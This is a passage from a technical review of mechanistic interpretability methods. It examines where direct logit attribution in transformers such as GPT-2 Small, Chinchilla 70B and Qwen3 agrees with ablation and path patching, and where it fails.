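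Shrinking the logits works as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong, as when GPT-2 Small predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". When the researchers disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell nearly to its level in the first half. Induction heads thus raise the next token's logit directly while also activating a neuron that shrinks all the logits, and direct attribution captures only the first effect.

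Entropy neurons also exist in other model families. The normalization scale explains around 80% of their effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and around 40% in Pythia and Gemma. A large output vector isn't a reliable way to find these neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons in the layer, and selected them by how much they write into the neglected directions.

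The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm further test the explanation. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. Ablating all three in the original lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Ablating them in the version without LayerNorm changed neither entropy nor loss. The neurons still wrote into the neglected directions, but their output could no longer affect the logits.

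### What the altered models show about the original

Freezing the normalization scale hides what entropy neurons do in GPT-2. The original model uses these neurons, even though GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without them. They are a counterexample to Heimersheim's argument that, because GPT-2 adapts so easily to losing LayerNorm, treating normalization as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour.

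The models without LayerNorm are also more overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, removing LayerNorm lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. Ablating the three entropy neurons in the original model changed it much less. In GPT-2 Small, ablating three such neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06, so removing LayerNorm did more than disable the entropy neurons.

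In ordinary GPT-2 models, the residual stream has a much larger norm at the first token than at other tokens, and many heads attend heavily to that token. Without LayerNorm, the norm at the first token is similar to the norm elsewhere, and the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token falls from 55% to 45%.

Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals. The altered models are useful for finding candidate mechanisms, since direct attribution in them has no scale error, but each candidate still needs to be tested in the original GPT-2. If the original model failed under a constant scale, that would not be evidence against direct attribution, because attribution uses the scale the model computed for each prediction, while the altered models use one average scale for all predictions.

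## Two circuits in GPT-2 Small checked by path patching

Two studies of the original GPT-2 Small combined interventions with the kind of projections used in direct attribution. One is the IOI study by Wang and colleagues, and the other examines how the model predicts the year an event ended. The goal of each was to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task.

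The IOI paper has two versions. In the conference abstract, Wang and colleagues describe 28 attention heads, which they found partly through projections. The preprint introduced path patching, and its circuit has 26 heads.

### Finding the heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran GPT-2 Small on an IOI prompt and on the same prompt with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both runs. Then, for each head, they reran the original prompt, replacing that head's output at the last position with its output from the unrelated-names run and holding every other head at its original value. The replacement carries no information about whether to favour "Mary" or "John", so patching a head that normally writes "Mary" should lower the logit difference.

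Only a few heads in the last layers had a large average effect on the logit difference across more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they called these negative name mover heads.

The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues projected each head's output onto the unembedding directions for "Mary" and "John" separately. The more a head attended to a name, the larger its output's projection onto that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This correlation is between attention and output, so it does not measure whether direct attribution agrees with path patching. The projections leave out the normalization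 scale, but approximate corrections for it gave similar correlations.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads would copy other names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, computed what a head would write if it attended only there, and applied the final normalization and the unembedding. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. With their outputs reversed in sign, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

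Path patching identified the heads that affect the choice between the names, and projecting each head's output showed which name it promotes.

### Why the name movers attend to Mary

Direct attribution can show that the name movers copy "Mary", but not why they attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Wang and colleagues found out why by patching what earlier heads send to the name movers, and then what still earlier heads send to those heads.

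A head's attention weights depend on how well a query vector, computed at the current position, matches a key vector at each position it can attend to. The head then copies value vectors from the positions with high weights. Path patching can target any of these three inputs separately. In the order in which the model computes it, the route for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is:

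1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", because the previous token heads' output there affects their keys. Both groups write a signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first occurred.
3. At the last position, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy this signal through their values. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
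4. The signal changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Three more heads with less clear attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) help by influencing the S-inhibition heads' keys.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals differed. The table shows the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

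| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer "John". Reversing both signals made the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers' weights had not changed, but their direct attributions would favour the wrong name.

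The position signal came from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the signal in these heads' outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of the effect.

### Heads that matter without writing the answer

The previous token, duplicate token and induction heads do their work in the IOI circuit at earlier positions, so that work has no direct effect on the prediction. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position and could affect the logits directly, but they were not among the heads with large effects when Wang and colleagues patched the paths to the logits. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that on ordinary web text, every head in layers 0 to 8 except 8.10 has a small direct effect. Head 8.10 is an S-inhibition head, so a head can act mainly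 through other heads on IOI and still have a noticeable direct effect on other text.

These four groups, including the three less clear heads, make up 13 of the circuit's 26 heads, so a researcher who ranked heads by direct attribution could miss half the circuit.

The circuit depends heavily on these heads. Wang and colleagues also removed groups of heads from the isolated circuit, with all heads outside it already mean-ablated. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, while removing the four S-inhibition heads lowered it to 0.24. (Elsewhere the paper gives the intact circuit about 3.1, which would not change the comparison.) Backup heads can take over some of the copying when the name movers are missing, but they presumably also need the signal about which name to avoid.

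If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this route implies, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model favored the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With similar sentences about John, the share was 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have guessed this weakness without knowing the circuit, but the name movers' direct attributions alone would not have suggested it.

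### Predicting a later year

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The score is the probability GPT-2 Small assigns to valid years minus the probability it assigns to invalid ones, and it averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

For path patching, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, many of which are wrong answers to the original prompt. They patched all 144 heads and 12 MLPs one at a time, changing only each component's direct contribution to the logits. Wang and colleagues had let later MLPs respond, so this version is closer to what direct attribution measures.

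MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. An MLP cannot read earlier positions, so attention heads must bring it the start year. Further patching showed that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1 and MLP 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8. When the paths in this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%. Swapping the two inputs lowered it to −36.6%, which means the model favoured invalid years.

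Hanna and colleagues then projected each component's output onto the unembedding directions of the two-digit years. They call this the logit lens, but it is direct logit attribution without the normalization scale. MLPs 9 and 10 promoted the years after the start year, and MLP 11 promoted roughly the first 50 of them.

The attention heads promoted the start year, 32, more than any other token in the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as information for the MLPs, which need the start year to promote later ones, rather than as a prediction of 32, which would be wrong.

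MLP 8 also promoted the start year and showed no sign of favouring later years. To find out why it mattered, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct path and its paths through later MLPs separately, and did the same for MLPs 9 and 10:

| Component | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
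| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs, so projecting its output onto the years misses most of its effect. The same projection captures most of MLP 10's effect but only about half of MLP 9's. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can affect the logits only directly.

### From layers to neurons

Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis for the individual neurons of MLP 10. They patched each neuron's direct path to the logits and found that most had almost no effect. They then projected the output vectors of the important neurons onto the year tokens.

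No single neuron can do the whole comparison, because the correct cutoff moves with the start year and the prompt changes only the size or sign of a neuron's effect. For example, one of the top ten neurons always promoted later years, and another lowered all years when the start year was near the end of the century. Added together, the ten neurons roughly separated valid from invalid years, and the top 100 or 200 did so more sharply.

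Because these projections omit normalization, Hanna and colleagues checked them in an appendix by patching, with the model's actual normalization applied in both runs. They recorded the logits of all the years in the unmodified run, patched a neuron's direct path with its output on the 01 prompt, and measured how each logit changed. For the three most important neurons, and for the summed effects of the ten neurons, the patterns were essentially the same as the projections except in magnitude. Patching all ten together gave the same result as adding up their separate effects. Hanna and colleagues report that this method can also reproduce their readings of heads and whole MLPs.

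The algebra of direct effects makes this agreement likely, so the appendix mainly tests whether recomputing the scale or subtracting the 01 output changes the pattern of promoted years. Neither changes it noticeably, but the appendix compares heatmaps and gives no numerical measure of agreement. The comparison also covers neurons chosen for their direct effects. Entropy neurons, which act through the scale, would probably fail the same test.

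Hanna and colleagues found less support for another of their interpretations when they tested it by ablation. A two-dimensional summary of the input to MLP 8 arranged the start years in order around a curve, which looked like a representation the model could use to compare numbers. Ablating those two dimensions changed performance little.

### When the direct effect is only part of the role

Path patching to the logits and direct logit attribution both measure a component's direct effect on the logits. If their results match, that effect was probably measured correctly, but neither method measures the effects the component has through later components.

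The name movers also affect the logits indirectly, through the negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value on a prompt with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". In a normal run, the name movers therefore raise the logit of "Mary" directly but also draw the negative heads' attention to "Mary", which leads those heads to lower the same logit. Wang and colleagues' patching to the logits could not detect this indirect effect because it held all the other heads fixed.

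McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' influence on head 10.7's attention into a part along the unembedding direction for "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part, which adds nothing to the projection onto "Mary", was slightly more important, so the steering is not simply a side effect of writing "Mary".

A component's role can also vary with the task. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of random tokens repeated twice, where induction heads can predict each next token by copying. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads with the largest direct contributions to that token's logit. In IOI, the same two heads matter because they send a position signal that affects the logits only through other heads.

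Showing that a component acts mostly through its direct path requires measuring its indirect paths too. McDougall and colleagues ablated the direct and indirect paths of head 10.7 separately on ordinary text and found that most of its effect on the loss was direct.

### Recovering the routes without path patching

Later work has tried to find these routes with less compute. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, so in principle it can detect indirect routes. But *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that the method gives the S-inhibition heads low scores, and that a strict cutoff removes some of them. The paper instead keeps many more connections at first and prunes them afterwards, which preserved all four heads.

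*Every Component Is a Lookup* starts from direct logit attribution and works backwards, dividing each component's score among the earlier components that formed its inputs. This takes a single run and no interventions. Over 100 IOI prompts, an S-inhibition head typically ranked first among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, but only tenth among those feeding their keys. Duplicate token and induction heads ranked first and second among those feeding the S-inhibition heads' values. These rankings match the route that path patching found. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also support the route with interventions. When they ablated any S-inhibition head, each of the earlier heads on the route mattered less.

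The backward tracing tested a known circuit, since the researchers chose the starting heads and inputs from Wang and colleagues' results. They left layer 0 out of these rankings because its heads scored high on every prompt. When they switched to prompts without a repeated name, duplicate token head 3.0's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. But the share of head 0.1, another duplicate token head, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%, so the scores alone could not show that head 0.1 helps detect repeated names.

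The greater-than circuit has had similar support. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used learned features in place of MLP neurons and, on one prompt, also traced the prediction to MLP 10 and head 9.1. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested four groups of connections that Hanna and colleagues had identified. With layer 0 excluded, at least one member of each group typically ranked in the top four. Individual members ranked lower; head 8.8, one of the six that path patching had linked to MLP 8, ranked 31st of 60. For this task the researchers had no matched prompt that removed the comparison between years, so they could not check which high scores were specific to that comparison.

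## Comparing direct attribution with ablation in larger models

GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so researchers could patch them one at a time. Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so the same test would take 5,120 runs per prompt. Direct attribution scores all the heads in a single run, which makes it a useful substitute if its scores match the results of intervening.

McGrath and colleagues found that direct attribution and ablation match poorly for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Studies of single heads and neurons in other models have had more varied results.

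### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of direct attribution with ablation in a large model, Chinchilla 70B. The model answered exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark by choosing one of four options labelled A to D. Given five worked examples first, it picked the right letter 68% of the time. Smaller models couldn't do the task, and the 7B model scored 26%, about what guessing would give.

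They measured each component's direct contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to the logits of the four letters. The subtraction leaves out components that only make the model answer with a letter of some kind. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of all positive contributions.

To measure total effects, the researchers took two questions with different correct letters. They replaced one component's output on the first question with its output on the second, recomputed the later layers, and recorded how much the second question's correct letter rose. They reported that the total effects tracked the direct ones "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects.

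That shortfall is bigger than it looks. Each component's scores for the four letters sum to zero, so a component that adds 3 to the correct letter subtracts an average of 1 from each of the others. The swap therefore replaces a contribution of about −1 to the second question's letter with one of +3. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters and later layers don't respond, that letter's logit should rise by 4, a third more than the direct attribution of 3.

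Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects, or that freezing the normalization scale may have distorted the direct contributions. The last seems the least likely cause, because they found that patching one component barely changed the final scale.

Head 24.18 (head 18 in layer 24) shows the opposite pattern, with a small direct contribution but a very large total effect. At the last position, it attends to the text of the correct answer and writes information from that text to the residual stream. Later heads, called correct letter heads, use this information to attend to the matching letter and then copy that letter to the output. When the researchers patched the paths from individual components to the correct letter heads' queries, head 24.18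 had the largest and most consistent effect on where those heads attended.

Heads 19.51 and 26.20 also attend to the text of the correct answer and influence the correct letter heads. Neither seems to be among the 32 heads with large direct contributions, because only heads 24.18 and 28.23 in that group drew much from the answer texts. Direct attribution therefore seems to have identified only one of the three.

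As a group, the 45 components did carry the answer. Patching all of them at once from the second question recovered most of the model's accuracy on that question.

The researchers considered dropping components with small total effects from the list, since later layers might be cancelling what those components wrote. They decided against it because the total effects were erratic. Head 30.26, for example, had a median total effect of zero over 1,024 prompts but a substantial effect on some of them. When the correct answer was B, nearly all 45 components had negative total effects, which the researchers could not explain. They suspect that backup behaviour distorts the effect of patching one component at a time. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the patching rather than the attribution.

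### What a strong correlation can hide

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They wrote 433 short prompts about everyday situations. In one, some soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the model has to choose whether the soup gets colder or warmer. For each head, they compared its direct attribution for the logit difference between the two answers with the effect of ablating it. They describe the agreement as very strong.

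They then extended their analysis to 15 models using direct attribution instead of intervention, which saved a lot of computation. Gemma 2 27B has 1,472 heads, so ablating each one on all 433 prompts would take more than 600,000 runs.

Their measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation, which can be high even when attribution is badly wrong about particular heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads:

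| Heads | Direct attribution | Loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head C | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other 97 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.91, but attribution gives twice the true loss for heads A and B, and it misses head C, which matters as much as head B. The factor of two doesn't lower the correlation because correlation doesn't depend on scale, and the 97 inactive heads raise it because both measures are zero for them. A strong correlation is good evidence that attribution finds many of the important heads, but it doesn't show that a head's score predicts the size of its effect.

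Heads like C exist in real models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) looked for the causes of sign errors in models' written mathematics. It measured how much each head contributed directly to the lead of the sign the model wrote. In a Gemma model, the late heads had zero direct attribution, but ablating them still changed the lead on one group of problems because they acted entirely through the MLPs after them.

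That study made such misses easier to find because the researchers ablated one head from the middle of the attribution ranking in each layer, as well as the heads ranked as pushing towards the wrong sign or against it. Wherever they ran both zero and mean ablation, the two agreed, and every head's effect was within ±0.17 in Qwen and ±0.09 in Llama.

### Removing the heads that attribution selects

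Another way to compare the two is to select a group of heads by direct attribution and then ablate the whole group. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* did this with six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer questions that depended on the meaning of a short passage hidden in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" in the passage while directly raising the logit of the answer "Yuki".

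The method splits each head's contribution to the answer token by source position. It then subtracts what an equally long stretch of the surrounding text contributes on average. If $\phi_t$ is the contribution from position $t$, the passage has $n$ tokens and the whole context has $N$, the score is

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{passage}} \phi_t \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{passage}} \phi_t$$

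averaged over the answer tokens in many trials. A head that pushes towards the answer equally from every position scores zero.

The researchers ablated the 50 highest-scoring of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads and compared the result with those from ablating 50 heads chosen in other ways. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on 800 new trials. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's written answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1.

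| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 random heads | about the same as with no ablation |
| 50 heads that copy the token they attend to, identified on the same task | 0.337 |
| 50 heads that copy the token they attend to, identified on a literal copying task | 0.292 |
| 50 heads with the highest score when attention weights replace contributions | 0.148 |
| 50 heads with the highest score | 0.000 |

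The attention-weight version uses the same formula but leaves out what each head writes, so comparing it with the full score shows how much the projection onto the answer adds. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, removing the heads selected by the full score did more damage. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the two versions performed about equally. In Gemma-3-27B, attention weights worked better. Ablating 20 heads selected by attention weights lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while ablating 20 selected by the full score lowered it only to 0.369.

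Without the 50 heads, Qwen3-8B could still recall well-known facts and do simple arithmetic, but its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, two other benchmarks that require finding information in long texts.

### Is the test circular?

Direct logit attribution selects heads that write towards the answer, but removing them doesn't necessarily destroy the answer, because later components can compensate. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

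The collapse in Qwen3-8B therefore shows that the rest of the model could not make up for losing these 50 heads. It is weaker evidence that the heads specialize in retrieval, because removing any 50 heads that contribute as strongly to the answer might have had the same effect.

A comparison with random heads can't rule this out, since most of them contribute little. The study's main control was the group of heads, mentioned earlier, that drew mostly on text outside the passage. These were the heads with the most negative scores, up to 50 of them, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads. The researchers conclude that a large contribution alone doesn't make a head important for retrieval, and that it matters where the contribution comes from.

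This control has two weaknesses. One is that a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the passage. This is the easier way to get one, because the formula scales down contributions from outside the passage. With a 20-token passage in a 2,000-token context, it scales them to about a hundredth of their size. To score −1, a head would have to add about 99 to the logit through the surrounding text, or subtract only 1 through the passage. If many of the heads were lowering the answer's logit, that would explain why removing them did no harm.

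The ablation is also a weakness because it replaced only each head's query, using an average query, so the head still attended somewhere and wrote an output. That would disrupt a head that has to find the passage, but a head that attends to much the same places whatever the query might keep most of its contribution. A stronger control would match the two groups on their total positive contribution to the answer and replace their outputs directly.

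The ablation also tests only heads selected by attribution, so it can show that a selected head doesn't matter but can't find important heads that attribution missed. The researchers checked for these separately with activation patching. Only two of patching's top ten heads were also in attribution's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the selected heads as important together, not as a list of heads that each matter alone.

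A test is more informative if attribution predicts which logits an ablation should change and which it should not. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, ran such a test on a much smaller model, with eight layers of eight heads. They trained it on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles, in which each digit from 1 to 9 may appear only once in every row, column and three-by-three box. The model has a separate token for placing each digit in each of the 81 cells.

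Direct attribution indicated that some heads in the middle layers attend to one part of the grid and lower the logits of digits already present there. Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three such heads and measured the logits of illegal placements, both in the head's own region and in another region of the same type:

| Head | Region | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the comparison region |
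|---|---|---|---|
| Head 6, layer 4 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Head 8, layer 5 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Head 3, layer 6 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing each head made illegal placements more likely where attribution predicted and slightly less likely elsewhere. The two to four layers after each head did not cancel the effect. General damage to the model would probably have changed both regions. But the test covers only three of the model's 64 heads, so it doesn't show how often attribution predicts the wrong result.

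### Why later layers tend to agree better

A component's total effect differs from its direct effect only if a later part of the model is affected by its output. In Chinchilla 70B, more than 3,500 other heads come after head 24.18, and any of them could use, amplify or cancel what it writes. A neuron in the last MLP has only the final normalization after it.

In the Sudoku model's final MLP, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the unembedding directions gave an average of +3.00 for all nine digits in that cell and almost zero for other cells. The layers before the final MLP had nearly always ranked the right digit first within the cell, so the neuron's role is to make the model fill that cell next. A logit difference between two digits in the same cell would not have shown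 this effect, because the neuron raises both logits about equally.

When the researchers ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, the correct placement's logit fell by 11.4. This can be consistent with the projection's +3.00, because the projection used only the neuron's weights, and the neuron's actual contribution also depends on how active it is. The researchers had selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher when the cell had one candidate left than otherwise. An activation of about 3.8 would turn +3.00 into 11.4.

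The same ablation added 0.66 to the logit for another cell that also had one candidate left. The neurons contribute almost nothing directly to the logits for other cells, so the likely cause is a smaller divisor in the final normalization.

Early components may also write in directions that later layers read but the unembedding does not, which leaves their direct attribution near zero. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) is meant to account for this difference between layers.

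For each layer $\ell$, the tuned lens learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that translate the residual stream $x_\ell$ at that layer into the form the unembedding expects:

$$x_\ell \;\to\; A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until decoding the translated stream gives predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones.

The same matrix can translate a single head's output $c$ before the projection, which changes the head's score from $c\cdot\tilde u/S$ to $(A_\ell c)\cdot\tilde u/S$. Suppose a head writes $(0,0,3,0)$, the two answers' unembedding directions differ by $(1,-1,0,0)$, and the scale is 3, so the head's direct attribution is zero. If later layers usually add half of the third entry to the first, the translation turns the output into $(1.5,0,3,0)$, and the score becomes 0.5.

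This new score is no longer a direct effect, but it doesn't measure the total effect, because the tuned lens learns its translation from correlations. If one head tends to be active at the same time as another that later layers depend on, the first head's score may include those layers' response to the second, even though removing the first head would not change that response.

The highest-scoring heads in the retrieval study were mostly in late layers, especially in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. One possible reason was that direct attribution undervalues early heads, so the study rescored the heads of Gemma-3-27B with the tuned lens. The high scores stayed in the late layers. Activation patching, which doesn't rely on the unembedding to score heads, also placed most of its top ten heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The important heads for this task therefore do seem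 to be mostly late in those models. But the two methods' top tens shared only two or three heads, so attribution can be right about the depth at which a task happens and still rank the individual heads there quite differently from an intervention.

Depth is therefore only a rough guide to whether a score is reliable. The Gemma heads that affected signs only through later MLPs were late in the model, and GPT-2's entropy neurons, which direct attribution largely misses, are in the last layer. Large direct contributions can also come from the middle of a network. In Chinchilla 70B, the head with the largest direct contribution was a correct letter head in layer 40, about halfway through the model.

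## Later layers that remove what earlier layers wrote

Direct attribution can also give an early head too much credit when a later component erases the head's output. Both components then get large scores, although together they add almost nothing. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case in a small model.

### One head and the six that cancel it

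The model, gelu-4l, is a GPT-2-style transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Neel Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, 80% of them web text and 20% Python code.

Janiak and colleagues checked how much of each component's output the residual stream still contained at later layers. They used the projection ratio of a vector $a$ onto the component's output $b$:

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

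If $a$ is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means $b$ is still fully present, and 0 means nothing along $b$ is left. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means this component writes against $b$. In the worked example, head A wrote $(6,0,1,1)$ and head B wrote $(-3,0,0,0)$. The ratio is $-18/38$, so head B removes about 47% of head A's output.

On 300 random samples of the training text, head 0.2 stood out because the ratio for its output stayed at about 1 from just after the head wrote through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer (2.2 to 2.7) consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, and the middle half of cases ranged from −1.128 to −0.700, so the six heads sometimes removed more than head 0.2 had written.

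The heads' opposite outputs could have a common cause. For example, all seven heads might respond to a token's position, without the later ones reading head 0.2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the vectors that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values, and left everything else unchanged, including where the heads attended. If the heads had only shared a cause, the later ones would have kept writing against head 0.2. Instead, their ratios went close to zero, and the ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91.

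Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the removal in layer 2 depends on this direct connection. The rest may depend on what the components in between computed from head 0.2's output, since the subtraction did not remove those results.

### Large scores that cancel

To see how this affects attribution, the researchers measured the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens at every position in 30 samples of training text. The six erasing heads also do other things, so the researchers isolated their response to head 0.2 by comparing their outputs with and without the subtraction. The response's contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with head 0.2's own contributions and a slope of −0.61, meaning that when head 0.2 contributed +1, the response contributed about −0.61 on average.

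Complete cancellation would give a slope of −1. The six heads remove about 91% of head 0.2's output along its own direction, but a logit difference depends on another direction, where they may remove a smaller share. Components after layer 2 may also cancel some of what remains.

Ordinary attribution can make head 0.2 look important for an answer and the erasing heads look opposed to it, even though together they change the logits much less than either score suggests. The cancellation is easy to miss because each erasing head's score also includes everything else that head wrote. Ablating head 0.2 should change the logits little, because the erasure disappears too. Blocking only the erasure could change them more.

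Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts that would make head 0.2's score misleading. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions align with its output, and wrote a prompt for each that made the token the model's top prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom" | " top" | 1.07 |
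| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State" | " University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition ending in "def" | " __" | " get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church" | " church" | 0.94 |

Head 0.2 had a sizeable direct attribution on all four prompts. The researchers replaced its input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 random samples, and its score hardly changed. So the head favours " bottom" over " top" even when the text has nothing to do with cupboards. The same replacement sharply changed the score of the highest-scoring head on each prompt.

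Janiak and colleagues conclude that head 0.2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The patching supports a narrower claim, that the head doesn't use the prompt to work out the answer. A head that adds 0.5 to the " bottom" logit in every context still adds 0.5 in this one. By McGrath and colleagues' definitions, head 0.2 does have a direct effect, and erasure makes its total effect small. Janiak and colleagues did not ablate the head on these four prompts, so the size of its total effect there is inferred from the erasure they measured on other text.

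They recommend activation patching as a check, along with averaging over prompts that have different correct answers. A head that always writes the same vector will help on some of those prompts and hurt on others, so its average score should be small. Averaging would not work if every prompt had " bottom" as its answer. The researchers chose the head and the tokens because these showed the problem well, so the study shows that erasure can make attribution misleading, but not how often it does.

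### Is the model freeing space?

One suggested purpose for erasure is to free space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, and that the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

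Elhage and colleagues had also seen hints of deletion in models' weights. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract whatever they detect. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back a negative version of what they read there. But Elhage and colleagues warned that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, for example when the context shows that an earlier guess was wrong. Such deletion would correct mistakes, and would make sense even if space were plentiful.

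If gelu-4l is freeing space, some component should use head 0.2's output before layer 2 removes it, and later components should then write something else in the same directions. Janiak and colleagues include the intermediate use in their definition of erasure, but their experiments don't test for it or for reuse of the directions. A stronger test would be to block the removal and see whether head 0.2's remaining output interferes with what later components write there. One could also train similar models with wider residual streams and check whether they erase less.

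The four prompts suggest another possible reason for the removal. If it weren't removed, head 0.2's output would push the model towards " bottom" and " Church" in every context. Removing it would improve predictions even if no later component used the space.

Some indirect evidence that space in the residual stream is scarce comes from *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025), which replaces the usual residual stream with a matrix that can grow without adding many parameters. Enlarging the matrix while holding model size and computation per example constant made training more efficient. This suggests that models benefit from more space, but not that later layers erase what earlier layers wrote to free it up.

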